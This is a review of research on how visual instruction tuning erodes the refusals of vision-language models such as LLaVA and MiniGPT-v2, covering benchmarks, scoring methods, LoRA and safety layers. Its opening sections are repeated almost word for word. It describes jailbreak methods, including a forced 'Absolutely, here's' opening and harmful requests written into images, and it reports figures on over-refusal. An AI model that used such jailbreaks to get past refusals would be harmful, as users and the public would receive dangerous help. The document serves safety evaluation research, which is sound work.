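# Erosion of language-model safety after visual instruction tuning

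## How vision-language models are built and how their refusals are tested

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model extended to take images as well as text. Developers usually start with a finished chat model, called the backbone, which already declines some harmful requests. They attach an image encoder to it and train the combination on pictures paired with questions and answers, a step called visual instruction tuning. Studies from 2023 and 2024 found that the resulting VLM declines harmful requests less often than its backbone did.

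That result could have two separate causes. Tuning changes the backbone's weights, which can change its answers even to plain text. An attached image also changes what the model computes for a request, even when the weights are unchanged. Researchers often conflate the two, so the design of the models and experiments matters a good deal when interpreting the numbers.

### From image to answer

Many of the experiments use some version of LLaVA, a VLM that Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning*. A user supplies a picture $X_v$ and a question. The picture goes to CLIP, an encoder that OpenAI had trained to match pictures with captions, and CLIP returns a grid of feature vectors, $Z_v = g(X_v)$. The backbone cannot use these directly, because they live in a different space from its word embeddings, so a small network, the projector, converts them. In the original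 LLaVA the projector is a single matrix $W$:

$$H_v = W \cdot Z_v$$

Each vector in $H_v$ has the same length as a word embedding. The backbone receives the image vectors and question tokens as one sequence and generates the answer token by token.

No step in this path turns the picture into words. If the picture shows the word "scam", the backbone receives the vectors the projector has learned to produce for such pictures, not the token "scam" from its text training. Those vectors may or may not trigger a refusal in the same way.

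Liu and colleagues train LLaVA in two stages, keeping the encoder frozen in both. Stage one updates only $W$ on 595,000 captioned pictures, to fit the projector to the backbone's existing embedding space. Stage two updates $W$ and all of the backbone's weights on 158,000 examples that a text-only GPT-4 wrote from captions and object coordinates. Both stages maximise the probability of the written answer, and neither has a safety component. Any refusals that survive stage two presumably do so because training did not happen to overwrite them.

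Most safety papers test LLaVA-1.5, a later version from the same group. In *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) replaced the matrix with a two-layer network, raised the image resolution, and used 558,000 examples for stage one and 665,000 for stage two. About 40,000 of the stage-two examples are text-only ChatGPT conversations. Stage two takes roughly 20 hours on eight GPUs.

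Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *MiniGPT-v2*, built a VLM on a different backbone, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, and trained it in three stages that move from loosely labelled web images towards conversation data. They trained the backbone with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weight matrices unchanged and learns a small correction to add to some of them. The correction still changes how the backbone answers text. Chen and colleagues added a text-only dataset to the last stage because conversational ability can decline after long vision-language training, but they did not examine refusals. By contrast, visual instruction tuning in InstructBLIP, another 2023 VLM, updates only the connecting module and leaves the backbone unchanged.

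Researchers still use the LLaVA recipe. *ViCA* (2026), for example, reuses LLaVA-1.5's training data and settings but changes how text attends to the image. This is weak evidence of how companies train their leading VLMs.

### Where the backbone's refusals come from

Vicuna, the backbone of LLaVA, seems to have learned to refuse requests largely by accident. The Vicuna Team (2023) made it by fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online. Some of those conversations must have contained refusals, which Vicuna probably learned to imitate. This is an inference, as the team's announcement does not discuss refusals. The team did acknowledge that it had not optimised Vicuna enough to guarantee safety, and it used OpenAI's moderation filter to screen inputs to its public demo.

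Meta deliberately trained Llama 2 Chat to refuse unsafe requests. According to *Llama 2* (2023), annotators wrote prompts meant to draw out unsafe answers, along with safe answers for the model to copy. After a few thousand of these, Meta switched to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which annotators picked the safest of several answers, a reward model learned their preferences, and the chat model trained against that reward. Finally, Meta had the model answer risky prompts preceded by an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant", then trained it on those answers without the instruction. When asked for a scam email requesting $10,000, an early version wrote one, while the final version declined and explained why.

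MiniGPT-v2 therefore starts with more safety training to lose than LLaVA does, and the same failure rate after tuning would mean a larger loss.

### What an experiment holds fixed

The scam email can serve as an example for three experiments that papers often treat as one.

One way to test whether visual instruction tuning weakens refusals is to give the same text-only request, such as "Write a scam email requesting 10,000 dollars", to Vicuna and to the LLaVA model built from it. Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) ran this comparison on LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-v2 in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*. Without an image, any difference in refusals must come from the changed weights, provided that the rest of the prompt is the same. In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) found that removing the default system prompt (the standing instructions ahead of the user's message) from the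 largest Llama 2 Chat model cut its full refusals of harmless questions from 38% to 14%, with no change to the weights. Zong and colleagues used each model's default system prompt where one existed and a generic one otherwise, so some backbones and their VLMs may have received different text. The comparison should find no difference for a model like InstructBLIP, whose language model is kept frozen during training.

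In the attached-image comparison, LLaVA receives the same sentence twice, once alone and once with a photograph of a beach. Because the weights and words are constant, the comparison isolates the effect of the picture. Gou, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran it on five VLMs in *Eyes Closed, Safety On*, the paper that proposes the remedy ECSO. It does not show whether the picture's content matters or merely the presence of image vectors. Testing that requires pairing the same sentence with different pictures. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) did this in *MM-SafetyBench*, pairing 300 harmful questions with a relevant picture and with a random one. (This is a different Liu from LLaVA's.)

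The VLM answering text with no image appears in both comparisons, so their results add up. Write $B$ for the backbone, $V$ for the VLM, $t$ for the harmful text, $v$ for the image, and $F$ for the share of requests that get a harmful answer:

$$F(V,t{+}v) - F(B,t) = [F(V,t) - F(B,t)] + [F(V,t{+}v) - F(V,t)]$$

The first bracket is the effect of tuning and the second is the effect of the image. If a paper reports only the left-hand side, readers can see the total effect but not how much comes from each.

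In the remaining experiment, the harmful part of the request moves from the text to the picture. The text becomes "Write the kind of email named in the picture", and the picture shows the words "scam email". The wording, the picture and the location of the harm all change at once. I would not read a rise in harmful answers here as erosion, because a model that had learned to refuse harmful sentences might still comply with its refusals fully intact, since the prompt contains no harmful sentence.

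## How vision-language models are built and how their refusals are tested

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model extended to take images as well as text. Developers usually start with a finished chat model, called the backbone, which already answers questions and declines some harmful requests. They attach an image encoder to it and train the combination on images paired with questions and answers, a step called visual instruction tuning. Studies from 2023 and 2024 found that the resulting VLM declines harmful requests less often than its backbone did.

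Two things could produce that result. Tuning changes the backbone's weights, which can change its answers even to plain text. An attached image also changes what the model computes for a request, even if the weights are unchanged. The literature often doesn't separate these effects, so interpreting the results depends heavily on how the models and experiments were designed.

### From image to answer

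Many of the experiments use some version of LLaVA, a VLM that Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning*. A user supplies a picture $X_v$ and a question. The picture goes to CLIP, an encoder that OpenAI had trained to match pictures with captions, and CLIP returns a grid of feature vectors, $Z_v = g(X_v)$. The backbone cannot use these directly, because they live in a different space from its word embeddings, so a small network, the projector, converts them. In the original LLaVA the projector is a single matrix $W$:

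$$H_v = W \cdot Z_v$$

Each vector in $H_v$ has the same number of dimensions as a word embedding. The backbone receives the image vectors and question tokens as one sequence and generates the answer token by token.

No step in this path turns the picture into words. If the picture shows the word "scam", the backbone receives the vectors the projector has learned to produce for such pictures, not the token "scam" from its text training. Those vectors may or may not trigger a refusal as the token would.

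Liu and colleagues train LLaVA in two stages. Stage one uses 595,000 captioned pictures and updates only the projector $W$, to fit it to the backbone's existing embedding space. Stage two updates $W$ and all of the backbone's weights, using 158,000 examples that a text-only GPT-4 wrote from captions and object coordinates. The encoder stays frozen throughout. Both stages maximise the probability of the written answer and neither has a safety component, so any refusals that survive stage two presumably survive because training didn't happen to overwrite them.

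Safety papers mostly test LLaVA-1.5, from the group that built LLaVA. In *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) replaced the original LLaVA's matrix with a two-layer network, raised the image resolution, and used 558,000 examples for stage one and 665,000 for stage two. About 40,000 of the stage-two examples are text-only ChatGPT conversations. Stage two takes roughly 20 hours on eight GPUs.

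Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *MiniGPT-v2*, built a VLM on a different backbone, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat. They trained it in three stages that move from loosely labelled web images towards conversation data. They used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the backbone's original weight matrices in place and learns a small correction to add to some of them. The correction still changes how the backbone answers text. Chen and colleagues added a text-only dataset to the last stage because, they write, conversational ability can decline after long vision-language training. They did not study refusals. By contrast, visual instruction tuning in InstructBLIP, another 2023 VLM, updates only the connecting module and leaves the backbone unchanged.

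The LLaVA recipe is still in use. *ViCA* (2026) reuses LLaVA-1.5's training data and settings but changes how text attends to the image. ViCA is a research model, so it is weak evidence of how companies train their leading VLMs.

### Where the backbone's refusals come from

Vicuna, the language model on which LLaVA is built, seems to have learned to refuse requests largely by accident. The Vicuna Team (2023) fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA on about 70,000 conversations that users had with ChatGPT and shared online. Some of these conversations presumably included refusals by ChatGPT, which Vicuna learned to imitate. This is an inference, because the team's announcement does not discuss refusals. The team acknowledges that it had not optimised Vicuna enough to guarantee safety, and it used OpenAI's moderation filter in its public demo.

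Meta trained Llama 2 Chat to refuse unsafe requests. According to *Llama 2* (2023), annotators first wrote prompts meant to draw out unsafe answers, along with safe answers for the model to copy. After a few thousand of these, Meta switched to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which annotators picked the safest of several answers, a reward model learned their preferences, and the chat model was trained against that reward. Finally, the model answered risky prompts that began with an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant", and Meta trained it on those answers with the instruction removed. When asked to write a scam email requesting 10,000 dollars, an early version complied, while the final version declined and explained why.

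MiniGPT-v2 therefore starts with more safety training to lose than LLaVA does, and the same failure rate after tuning could mean a larger loss.

### What an experiment holds fixed

The scam email can serve as an example for three experiments that papers often treat as one.

One way to test whether visual instruction tuning has changed a model's refusals is to send the same request, such as "Write a scam email requesting 10,000 dollars", to Vicuna and to the LLaVA model built from it, without an image. Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) ran this text-only comparison on LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-v2 in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*. With no image involved, a difference in refusals has to come from the changed weights, provided that the rest of the prompt is the same. Changing the prompt can also change refusals. In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) found that removing the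 original system prompt (the standing instructions ahead of the user's message) from the largest Llama 2 Chat model cut its full refusals of harmless questions from 38% to 14%. Zong and colleagues used each model's default system prompt where one existed and a generic one otherwise, which leaves some doubt whether each vision-language model received the same text as the language model it was built from. The comparison should find no difference for a model like InstructBLIP, because its training leaves the language model's weights unchanged.

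The attached-image comparison sends LLaVA the same sentence twice, once alone and once with a photograph of a beach. Because the weights and words stay the same, the comparison isolates the effect of the picture. *Eyes Closed, Safety On* (Gou, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which proposes a remedy called ECSO, ran this comparison on five VLMs. The comparison does not show whether the picture's content matters or only the presence of image vectors. Testing that requires pairing the same sentence with different pictures. *MM-SafetyBench* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023; a different Liu from LLaVA's) did this by pairing 300 harmful questions with a relevant picture and with a random one.

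The VLM answering text with no image appears in both comparisons, so their results add up. Write $B$ for the backbone, $V$ for the VLM, $t$ for the harmful text, $v$ for the image, and $F$ for the share of requests that get a harmful answer:

$$F(V,t{+}v) - F(B,t) = [F(V,t) - F(B,t)] + [F(V,t{+}v) - F(V,t)]$$

The left bracket is the effect of tuning and the right bracket is the effect of the image. If a paper reports only the total, readers cannot tell how much of it comes from each effect.

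The remaining experiment moves the harmful content from the text to the picture. The text becomes "Write the kind of email named in the picture", and the picture shows the words "scam email". The wording, the picture and the location of the harm all change at once. A rise in harmful answers is then weak evidence of erosion, because a model with its refusals fully intact might still comply. It had learned to decline harmful sentences, and this prompt doesn't contain one. The comparison does measure how much harmful help a user can get from the model this way, provided the model can read the words in the picture. A VLM that can't read them will give a useless answer, which counts as safe.

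In some newer datasets, neither the text nor the image in a request has to be harmful on its own. *ContraSafe-VL* (2026) has 10,115 pairs in which the same words are safe with one picture and unsafe with another. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) uses a strong VLM to write questions that become harmful only next to a particular everyday photograph. A text-only backbone could not have learned to refuse these combinations, so a VLM's failure to refuse them does not show that tuning removed any safety behavior the backbone had.

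### The test sets

AdvBench, a list of about 500 harmful instructions, is the usual source for the text-only comparison. XSTest checks whether models wrongly refuse safe requests. It has 250 safe questions worded like unsafe ones, such as how to kill a Python process, and 200 unsafe counterparts that differ by as few words as possible.

Adding harmless pictures to a list of harmful text requests turns it into a test with attached images. *Layer-wise Alignment* (2024) does this with AdvBench and ordinary photographs. VLSafe already pairs each of its 1,110 harmful text requests with a harmless picture that the model does not need in order to answer. For example, one request asks how to use skis to hurt people and comes with a photograph of a skier.

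FigStep belongs to the moved-harm comparison because the request is written in the image, while the accompanying text looks innocent. *The Safety Reminder* (2025) describes it as 10 categories of 50 images, which matches the 500 pairs that *DAVSP* (2025) reports.

MM-SafetyBench is the largest of these sets. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 write questions for 13 scenarios, from fraud to financial advice, and removed those that GPT-4 itself answered precisely, which left 1,680. They reduced each question to a key phrase and made three images from it: a picture generated by Stable Diffusion (SD), the phrase in black letters on white (OCR, for optical character recognition), and the generated picture with the phrase written underneath (SD+OCR). They then rewrote the questions to refer to the images. Pairing each question with its three images gives 5,040 examples. Some published figures come from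 a "tiny" version with 168 questions.

The SD images can fail to convey the harmful part of a request. In one example from Gou and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5 responds to an SD image by explaining how to set up a workspace for a computer project, which is harmless but not a refusal.

Five of the 13 scenarios (political lobbying, legal opinion, financial advice, health consultation and government decisions) differ in kind from the rest. An answer on health counts as safe only if the model says that it lacks certification and adds a warning, and an answer on politics only if the model withholds any opinion. With no image attached, LLaVA-1.5-7B fails these scenarios between 79% and 95% of the time. Because the published average gives every scenario equal weight, including these five raises the model's text-only failure rate from about 11% to 41%. Gou and colleagues drop them because even text-only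 models do badly on them, which leaves 972 questions. *The Safety Reminder* drops the same five but cites their low attack success rates, the reverse of what the MM-SafetyBench results show. Averages over 8 scenarios are not comparable with averages over 13.

### Scores and judges

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful test requests that get a harmful or non-refusing answer, so lower is safer. The harmless rate is the share of answers judged harmless, so higher is safer. The two rates would sum to 100% if a single judge gave each answer one of two labels, and papers often read as if they did.

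However, a VLM that doesn't refuse may still give a harmless response because it misunderstood the question, so Liu and colleagues report the refusal rate separately. IDEFICS, an open VLM they tested, stayed safe by producing irrelevant text. A low ASR with a low refusal rate suggests that the model is confused.

Over-refusal means refusing harmless requests. It should be measured alongside ASR in the text-only comparison, because a model that had become more compliant about everything would show more harmful answers and fewer needless refusals. Confusingly, Zong and colleagues also use the label ASR for the safe half of XSTest, where it means the share of safe questions that the model did not refuse, so higher is better.

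A person or a program then has to label the answers. Keyword matching searches for stock phrases such as "I cannot" and counts every answer without one as a successful attack. If a VLM answers the scam request with "I cannot recommend this, but here is a draft", keyword matching counts a refusal. If it says only that the picture shows a beach, keyword matching counts a successful attack. Röttger and colleagues graded XSTest by hand because refusals take many forms and differ between models. GPT-4 nearly always refused in one short sentence, while other models' refusals were often long and varied. They also needed a category for partial refusals, where the model declines and then answers anyway. Keyword matching is a concern for the text-only comparison because tuning could change how a model words its refusals without changing how often it refuses, which would falsely register as erosion.

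A safety classifier such as Meta's Llama Guard labels the content of an answer, so it should classify both scam-email cases correctly. Zong and colleagues use Llama Guard as a second check alongside keyword matching, though they expect it to miss some harmful text. A text-only classifier is at a further disadvantage in the moved-harm comparison, because half of the request is in an image that the classifier doesn't receive.

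When GPT-4 judges responses, it applies the standard of harm set by the researchers' prompt. Liu and colleagues had three engineers compare GPT-4's verdicts with their own and found them similar in quality; Gou and colleagues checked GPT-4's verdicts by hand. Both groups tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on the OCR images of MM-SafetyBench, so their results can be roughly compared. In seven of the eight scenarios they share, the failure rates agree to within four percentage points. In the pornography scenario, Liu and colleagues report 53% and Gou and colleagues 24%. One possible reason is that a tame reply to a sexual request engages with the request but is harmless, so it could fail a test for engagement and pass a test for harm. The model may also have given the two groups different answers, and the published rates are not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

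## Why refusals weaken even when no image is shown

Even when the user sends only text, a VLM can answer harmful requests that its backbone refuses. Zong and colleagues found this when they compared three backbones with their VLMs on text-only prompts. They ran AdvBench twice, first as written and then with an added line telling the model to begin its answer with "Absolutely, here's". The added line is a simple jailbreak, a wording designed to get past a refusal. It exploits a model's tendency to continue complying once it has started by agreeing.

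The table gives the percentage of requests that each model did not refuse, as measured by keyword matching. Lower percentages are safer, except in the last column, where a higher percentage means fewer needless refusals.

| Model | AdvBench | AdvBench with added line | XSTest, unsafe questions | XSTest, safe questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B (backbone) | 3.28 | 69.42 | 9.5 | 74.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 6.45 | 78.27 | 26.5 | 91.2 |
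| LLaVA-1.5-7B, LoRA | 10.62 | 82.31 | 31.0 | 88.0 |
| Vicuna-13B (backbone) | 0.38 | 49.81 | 5.5 | 75.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 2.12 | 74.23 | 10.0 | 85.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, LoRA | 4.42 | 82.69 | 14.5 | 86.0 |
| Llama 2 Chat 7B (backbone) | 0.00 | 7.50 | 3.0 | 68.4 |
| MiniGPT-v2 (LoRA) | 19.04 | 22.50 | 16.5 | 88.8 |

Every VLM refuses less than its backbone, but the size of the change varies a lot. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered about 16 more of AdvBench's 500 requests than its backbone, Vicuna, and 34 more of XSTest's 200 unsafe questions. Tuning preserved most of Vicuna's refusals of AdvBench's blatant instructions. MiniGPT-v2 changed more on AdvBench, answering almost one in five instructions, while its backbone, Llama 2 Chat, refused them all. But MiniGPT-v2 refused more than three quarters of the requests with the added line, compared with about a fifth for LLaVA-1.5-7B, so some of Meta's safety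 training must have survived.

I put less weight on the 13B models. When Zong and colleagues rescored the answers with Llama Guard, LLaVA-1.5-13B's failure rate on plain AdvBench requests was 0.38%, against 0.19% for its backbone, and both models failed 1% of XSTest's unsafe questions. By this scoring, the erosion in the 13B model appears only with the added line, where the rate rises from 65% to 82%. Llama Guard may be too lenient, since it passed a fake product review that LLaVA-1.5-13B wrote on request. For LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-v2, both scoring methods show that plain requests became more likely to succeed.

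A difference in system prompts could more easily explain the MiniGPT-v2 result. Needless refusals fell from 31.6% for Llama 2 Chat to 11.2% for MiniGPT-v2, but Röttger and colleagues got a similar drop in a larger Llama 2 Chat model by changing only the system prompt, without any tuning.

Pantazopoulos, Parekh and colleagues (2024), in *Learning To See But Forgetting To Follow*, used human labels, which avoids the problems with keywords and classifiers. They compared LLaVA-1.5-13B, Qwen-VL-Chat and InternLM-XComposer2 with their language-model backbones, and all three VLMs gave harmful answers more often. LLaVA's rate was 6 points above that of its backbone, Vicuna, on plain questions and 27.5 points above it with jailbreak prompts. There were only 40 plain questions, so 6 points is two or three answers. The VLMs also received a blank image in the condition meant to imitate text-only use,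 so some of the gap could come from that image.

### Why a small correction can do more damage

Zong and colleagues tested LLaVA in two versions, one with all of the backbone's weights updated and one trained with LoRA. LoRA, which MiniGPT-v2 also uses, builds its correction to a frozen weight matrix $W_0$ by multiplying two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, with $r$ much smaller than $d$ or $k$. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and $r = 64$, LoRA trains about 520,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. LoRA is still common in this field. For example, *Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment* (2026) uses it to train several VLMs.

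In Zong and colleagues' tests, the LoRA versions of LLaVA were less safe than the fully tuned ones on every harmful test set, even though LoRA trains far fewer parameters. A small $r$ limits how many independent directions the correction can act in, but not how large the correction is. One direction may be enough to weaken refusals, since Arditi and colleagues (2024) traced refusal in language models to a single direction in their activations.

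Zong and colleagues suggest that LoRA learns more readily from small amounts of data and so absorbs the few harmful examples in the training set. The learning rate is another possible explanation. In their later safety training of LLaVA, they used a rate 20 times higher for LoRA than for full tuning. If the original LLaVA runs had a similar gap, the two methods differed in learning rate as well as in the number of trained weights.

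### Whether harmful training data is to blame

The simplest explanation for the erosion would be that LLaVA copied harmful answers from its training set. Zong and colleagues used Llama Guard to check that set, and it flagged 247 examples, including explicit sexual material, insults against religions, references to drug abuse, and jailbreak prompts. That is about one example in 2,700, although Llama Guard presumably missed some. Even so few examples could matter. Zong and colleagues cite Qi and colleagues (2023), who found that fine-tuning on even a little text can compromise a language model's safety.

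Retraining LLaVA without the flagged examples lowered the fully tuned 7B model's failure rate on XSTest's unsafe questions from 26.5% to 22.5%, reversing 4 points of the 17-point increase over Vicuna. The LoRA version improved more, from 31% to 21.5%, and ended about level with the fully tuned model. This fits the idea that LoRA is more sensitive to a few bad examples.

The benefit of cleaning is less clear under Llama Guard's scoring, where the cleaned 7B model does better on XSTest (8% against 11%) but worse on AdvBench (9.4% against 6.9%). So the harmful examples probably did some damage, especially with LoRA, but most of the 7B model's loss of safety remains after they are removed.

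Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, filtered the data before training Llama 2 Chat 7B with the LLaVA-1.5 recipe. They ran Llama Guard 3, a newer version of the classifier, over every question and answer in both training stages, and ran a detector for sexual or otherwise unsafe content over every image. They dropped any example that either check flagged. During training, they tested the model every 400 steps.

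The average text-only ASR rose during training, from 10.4% for the backbone to 54.4% for the finished VLM. It rose from 10.9% to 58.1% on WildJailbreak, a test set that draws on jailbreaks people had used in practice, and from 6.5% to 26.2% on the other test set, SorryBench. These figures imply that WildJailbreak carries almost 90% of the weight in the average. The 44-point rise is therefore mostly a loss of resistance to jailbreaks, and I would not compare it directly with Zong and colleagues' figures for plain AdvBench requests.

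This is fairly strong evidence that tuning can erode refusals without harmful examples, especially because Llama Guard 3 both filtered the training data and judged the finished model's answers. It should have removed answers like the ones it counted as harmful from the training set, so the model is unlikely to have copied them directly.

The experiment does not show how much harmful data adds to the loss of safety, because measuring that requires the same model trained on unfiltered data. Lee and colleagues report scores for the public LLaVA-1.5-7B, which could have served as a control for a second VLM they built on Vicuna. But all four scores are identical to the last digit for both, so they probably describe a single model.

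If the examples are harmless, something else about the training must weaken refusals. The answers in visual instruction data are nearly always helpful, and without a safety component, nothing in the training penalises a change that also makes refusals less likely. Pantazopoulos and colleagues describe this as forgetting, in which a model loses the ability to refuse, as it would any other task, when later training provides no practice. They did not test this hypothesis.

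If refusals weaken through ordinary forgetting, other skills should suffer too, but the evidence on this conflicts. Lee and colleagues found the same average score, 51.4%, before and after tuning on seven tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and languages. Zong and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 36.5% on MMLU, a broad exam of academic subjects, against 48.6% for Vicuna. Refusals may be unusually fragile, or Lee and colleagues may have chosen tests on which scores happened not to fall.

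### A general readiness to comply

LLaVA-1.5-7B answers more of XSTest's unsafe questions than Vicuna does, but it also answers more of the safe ones (last column of the table). Zong and colleagues describe a greater tendency to accept instructions, whether or not they are harmful. This could be because the model has become worse at telling harmful questions from harmless ones, or because it tells them apart as well as before but requires stronger signs of harm before it refuses.

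Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate these possibilities, offers a rough test. Suppose the model assigns each question a score for how harmful it looks and refuses above some threshold. If the scores of safe and unsafe questions follow normal distributions with equal spread, the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(S) - \Phi^{-1}(U)$$

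where $S$ is the share of safe questions answered, $U$ is the share of unsafe questions answered, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution. Moving the threshold changes $S$ and $U$ but leaves $d'$ alone.

Zong and colleagues' figures give $d' = 1.95$ for Vicuna-7B and 1.98 for the fully tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B. The 13B pair goes from 2.28 to 2.33. From Llama 2 Chat to MiniGPT-v2, $d'$ drops from 2.36 to 2.19, but with 450 questions a difference of that size could easily be chance. On XSTest, then, the change looks almost entirely like a shift in the refusal threshold. The user still gets more harmful answers, but the model seems to have kept what it needs to recognise a harmful question, so a remedy might only have to move the threshold back.

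Lee and colleagues' results for Llama 2 Chat are consistent with this. ASR rose, while over-refusal on XSTest fell from 68.0% to 19.6%. The starting figure is puzzling, because Zong and colleagues' keyword count implies only 31.6% for the same backbone. Both studies found a large fall, but they may not have counted the same thing, because Lee and colleagues describe their scoring as keyword matching in one place and as GPT-4 judgement in another.

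A general readiness to comply should reduce refusals of both harmful and harmless requests, but the results for Vicuna are mixed. When Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with Vicuna-7B as the backbone, the text-only ASR rose from 11.6% to 58.7%, while over-refusal barely changed, from 27.3% to 25.3%. Zong and colleagues started from almost the same over-refusal rate for Vicuna, 26%, but found that it fell to 8.8% after tuning. Differences in scoring or training data could explain the disagreement, but the published figures are not enough to tell.

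Both findings could also be right, each for a different kind of request. XSTest consists of plain questions, whereas most of Lee and colleagues' attack success rate comes from jailbreaks. A model could become less resistant to disguised requests without becoming much more willing to answer plain ones. I suspect a moved threshold explains much of the change on plain requests and less of the change on jailbreaks.

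### The layers that matter for refusals

Lee and colleagues also looked for where in the network the damage occurs. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, 32 in Llama 2 Chat 7B, and each layer transforms the activations it receives and passes them to the next. Shen Li and colleagues (2024), working on text-only models, had identified layers 6 to 14 as the most important for recognising and refusing malicious requests, and called them safety layers.

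To see whether tuning had disturbed these layers, Lee and colleagues gave harmful questions to the backbone and to the VLM and compared the activations at the last token. If $h_\ell$ and $h'_\ell$ are the two models' activations at layer $\ell$, their cosine similarity is

$$s_\ell = \frac{h_\ell \cdot h'_\ell}{\lVert h_\ell \rVert \, \lVert h'_\ell \rVert}$$

A similarity of 1 means that the two vectors point in the same direction. The similarity was close to 1 in the earliest layers, around 0.5 in layers 6 to 14, and around 0.2 near the final layer. It fell gradually during training.

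This analysis measures activations, although Lee and colleagues present it as an analysis of the model's weights. Each layer works on the output of the one below, so a change to layer 3 alone would alter the activations of every layer above it. Low similarity at layer 10 therefore does not show that layer 10's weights have changed much. The analysis also used only harmful questions, so it does not rule out the same drop in similarity for harmless ones, such as a question about cooking.

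The freezing experiment is more informative. Lee and colleagues repeated the tuning several times, each time freezing one block of layers at its original weights and training the rest.

| Frozen layers | Text-only ASR | ASR with images | Over-refusal | Accuracy on image tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6 | 97.3 | 25.1 | 64.3 |
| 0 to 5 | 65.3 | 98.4 | 21.3 | 65.1 |
| 6 to 14 | 41.3 | 91.5 | 27.4 | 65.2 |
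| 15 to 31 | 61.6 | 97.9 | 26.1 | 48.3 |

Freezing layers 6 to 14 reduced the text-only ASR by 17 points without hurting performance on image tasks. Freezing layers 15 to 31 gave no such benefit, although that block is almost twice as large and its activations had diverged more. So the improvement can't come just from training fewer weights. Over-refusal hardly rose, which again suggests that a moved threshold does not fully explain Lee and colleagues' results.

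Freezing the safety layers prevented only a little over a third of the increase in ASR from the backbone's 10.4%, and about a quarter of the increase with Vicuna. One likely reason the protection was incomplete is that frozen layers still receive input from retrained layers below and pass output to retrained layers above. With images, the ASR stayed above 90%. Small differences in the table deserve caution, because the model with no frozen layers has an ASR of 58.6% here but 54.4% in the main results, even though both figures appear to describe the same set-up.

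In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026; a different Li from the one who identified the safety layers) searched ten recent VLMs for individual neurons that cause refusals of harmful text. They tested each neuron by replacing its activation with its average value on safe questions and measuring how much less likely the model became to open with a refusal. They found between 48 and 130 such neurons per model, under 0.01% of the total on average, again concentrated in the middle layers. Switching them all off cut refusals of similar requests by 9 to 33 points, though in some models this mostly removed the stock refusal phrases and left the decision to refuse in place. If refusals depend on so few neurons, that may help explain how training on unrelated pictures could disturb them, but the study did not compare models before and after tuning.

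### Models of 2025 and 2026

All the backbone comparisons so far involve models from 2023 and 2024. A literature search found no study that sends the same harmful text to a 2025 or 2026 VLM and to the language model it was built on. Recent papers still rely on the older result. *Compositional Unalignment*, for example, cites Zong and colleagues for the claim that visual instruction tuning weakens inherited safety.

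Li and colleagues sent harmful text with no image to their ten VLMs, which include Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Gemma 4, but did not report refusal rates for the backbones. The models refused between 79.2% (GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking) and 99.6% (Qwen3.5-9B) of the requests, and eight of the ten refused more than 90%. These rates overstate how often the models refuse harmful text in general, because the researchers deliberately chose requests that models tend to refuse as text. The results show that a current VLM can reliably refuse plain harmful text, but not whether its backbone would have refused more.

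Changes in training may reduce this erosion. LLaVA's training ends with visual instruction tuning. According to *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026), Qwen3-VL goes through supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, part of which aims to match human preferences. A later stage like this could restore refusals that an earlier one weakened.

The original comparison is also harder to interpret if a developer trains the model on images first and teaches refusals afterwards, because the backbone then has no safety training to lose. Four of the ten models that Li and colleagues tested are natively multimodal, so they may have no separate text-only backbone to test.

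The closest recent evidence comes from a further round of tuning that turns ordinary VLMs into reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. *SafeMLRM* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared five of these models with the four VLMs they came from. On what appear to be plain text requests, the average ASR rose from 28.2% to 59.5%. Part of the increase came from harmful material in the reasoning steps, but ASR still rose by about 26 points when only the final answers were counted. *Think in Safety* (2025) also compares multimodal reasoning models with ordinary VLMs.

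The averages understate the change for clearly harmful requests because they include financial and health advice, where the original VLMs already did badly. GPT-4o-mini rated the harm in answers about illegal activity on a scale from 0 to 5. Qwen2.5-VL scored 0.04, while R1-Onevision, a reasoning model built from it, scored 3.03. Unlike Zong and colleagues' comparison, this one starts from a VLM, but it shows that models from 2025 can still lose refusals when developers train them for something else.

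Safety does not always decline. Mulberry-Llama, a reasoning model built from Llama 3.2 Vision, had an attack success rate on plain requests 4.8 points lower than the original model's. Fang and colleagues could not explain this exception. Mulberry models built from two other VLMs became less safe, so the starting model probably matters.

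## What changes when an image is attached

Safety can erode much more when the user adds a picture than it does on plain text requests. Gou and colleagues gave five VLMs the 1,110 harmful requests in VLSafe, with and without the harmless photographs that accompany them. Nearly 100% of each model's answers were harmless without the photographs, but adding them cut that rate to about 20% for every model except Qwen-VL-Chat. The paper's other figures imply a rate of 20.5% for LLaVA-1.5-7B with the photographs.

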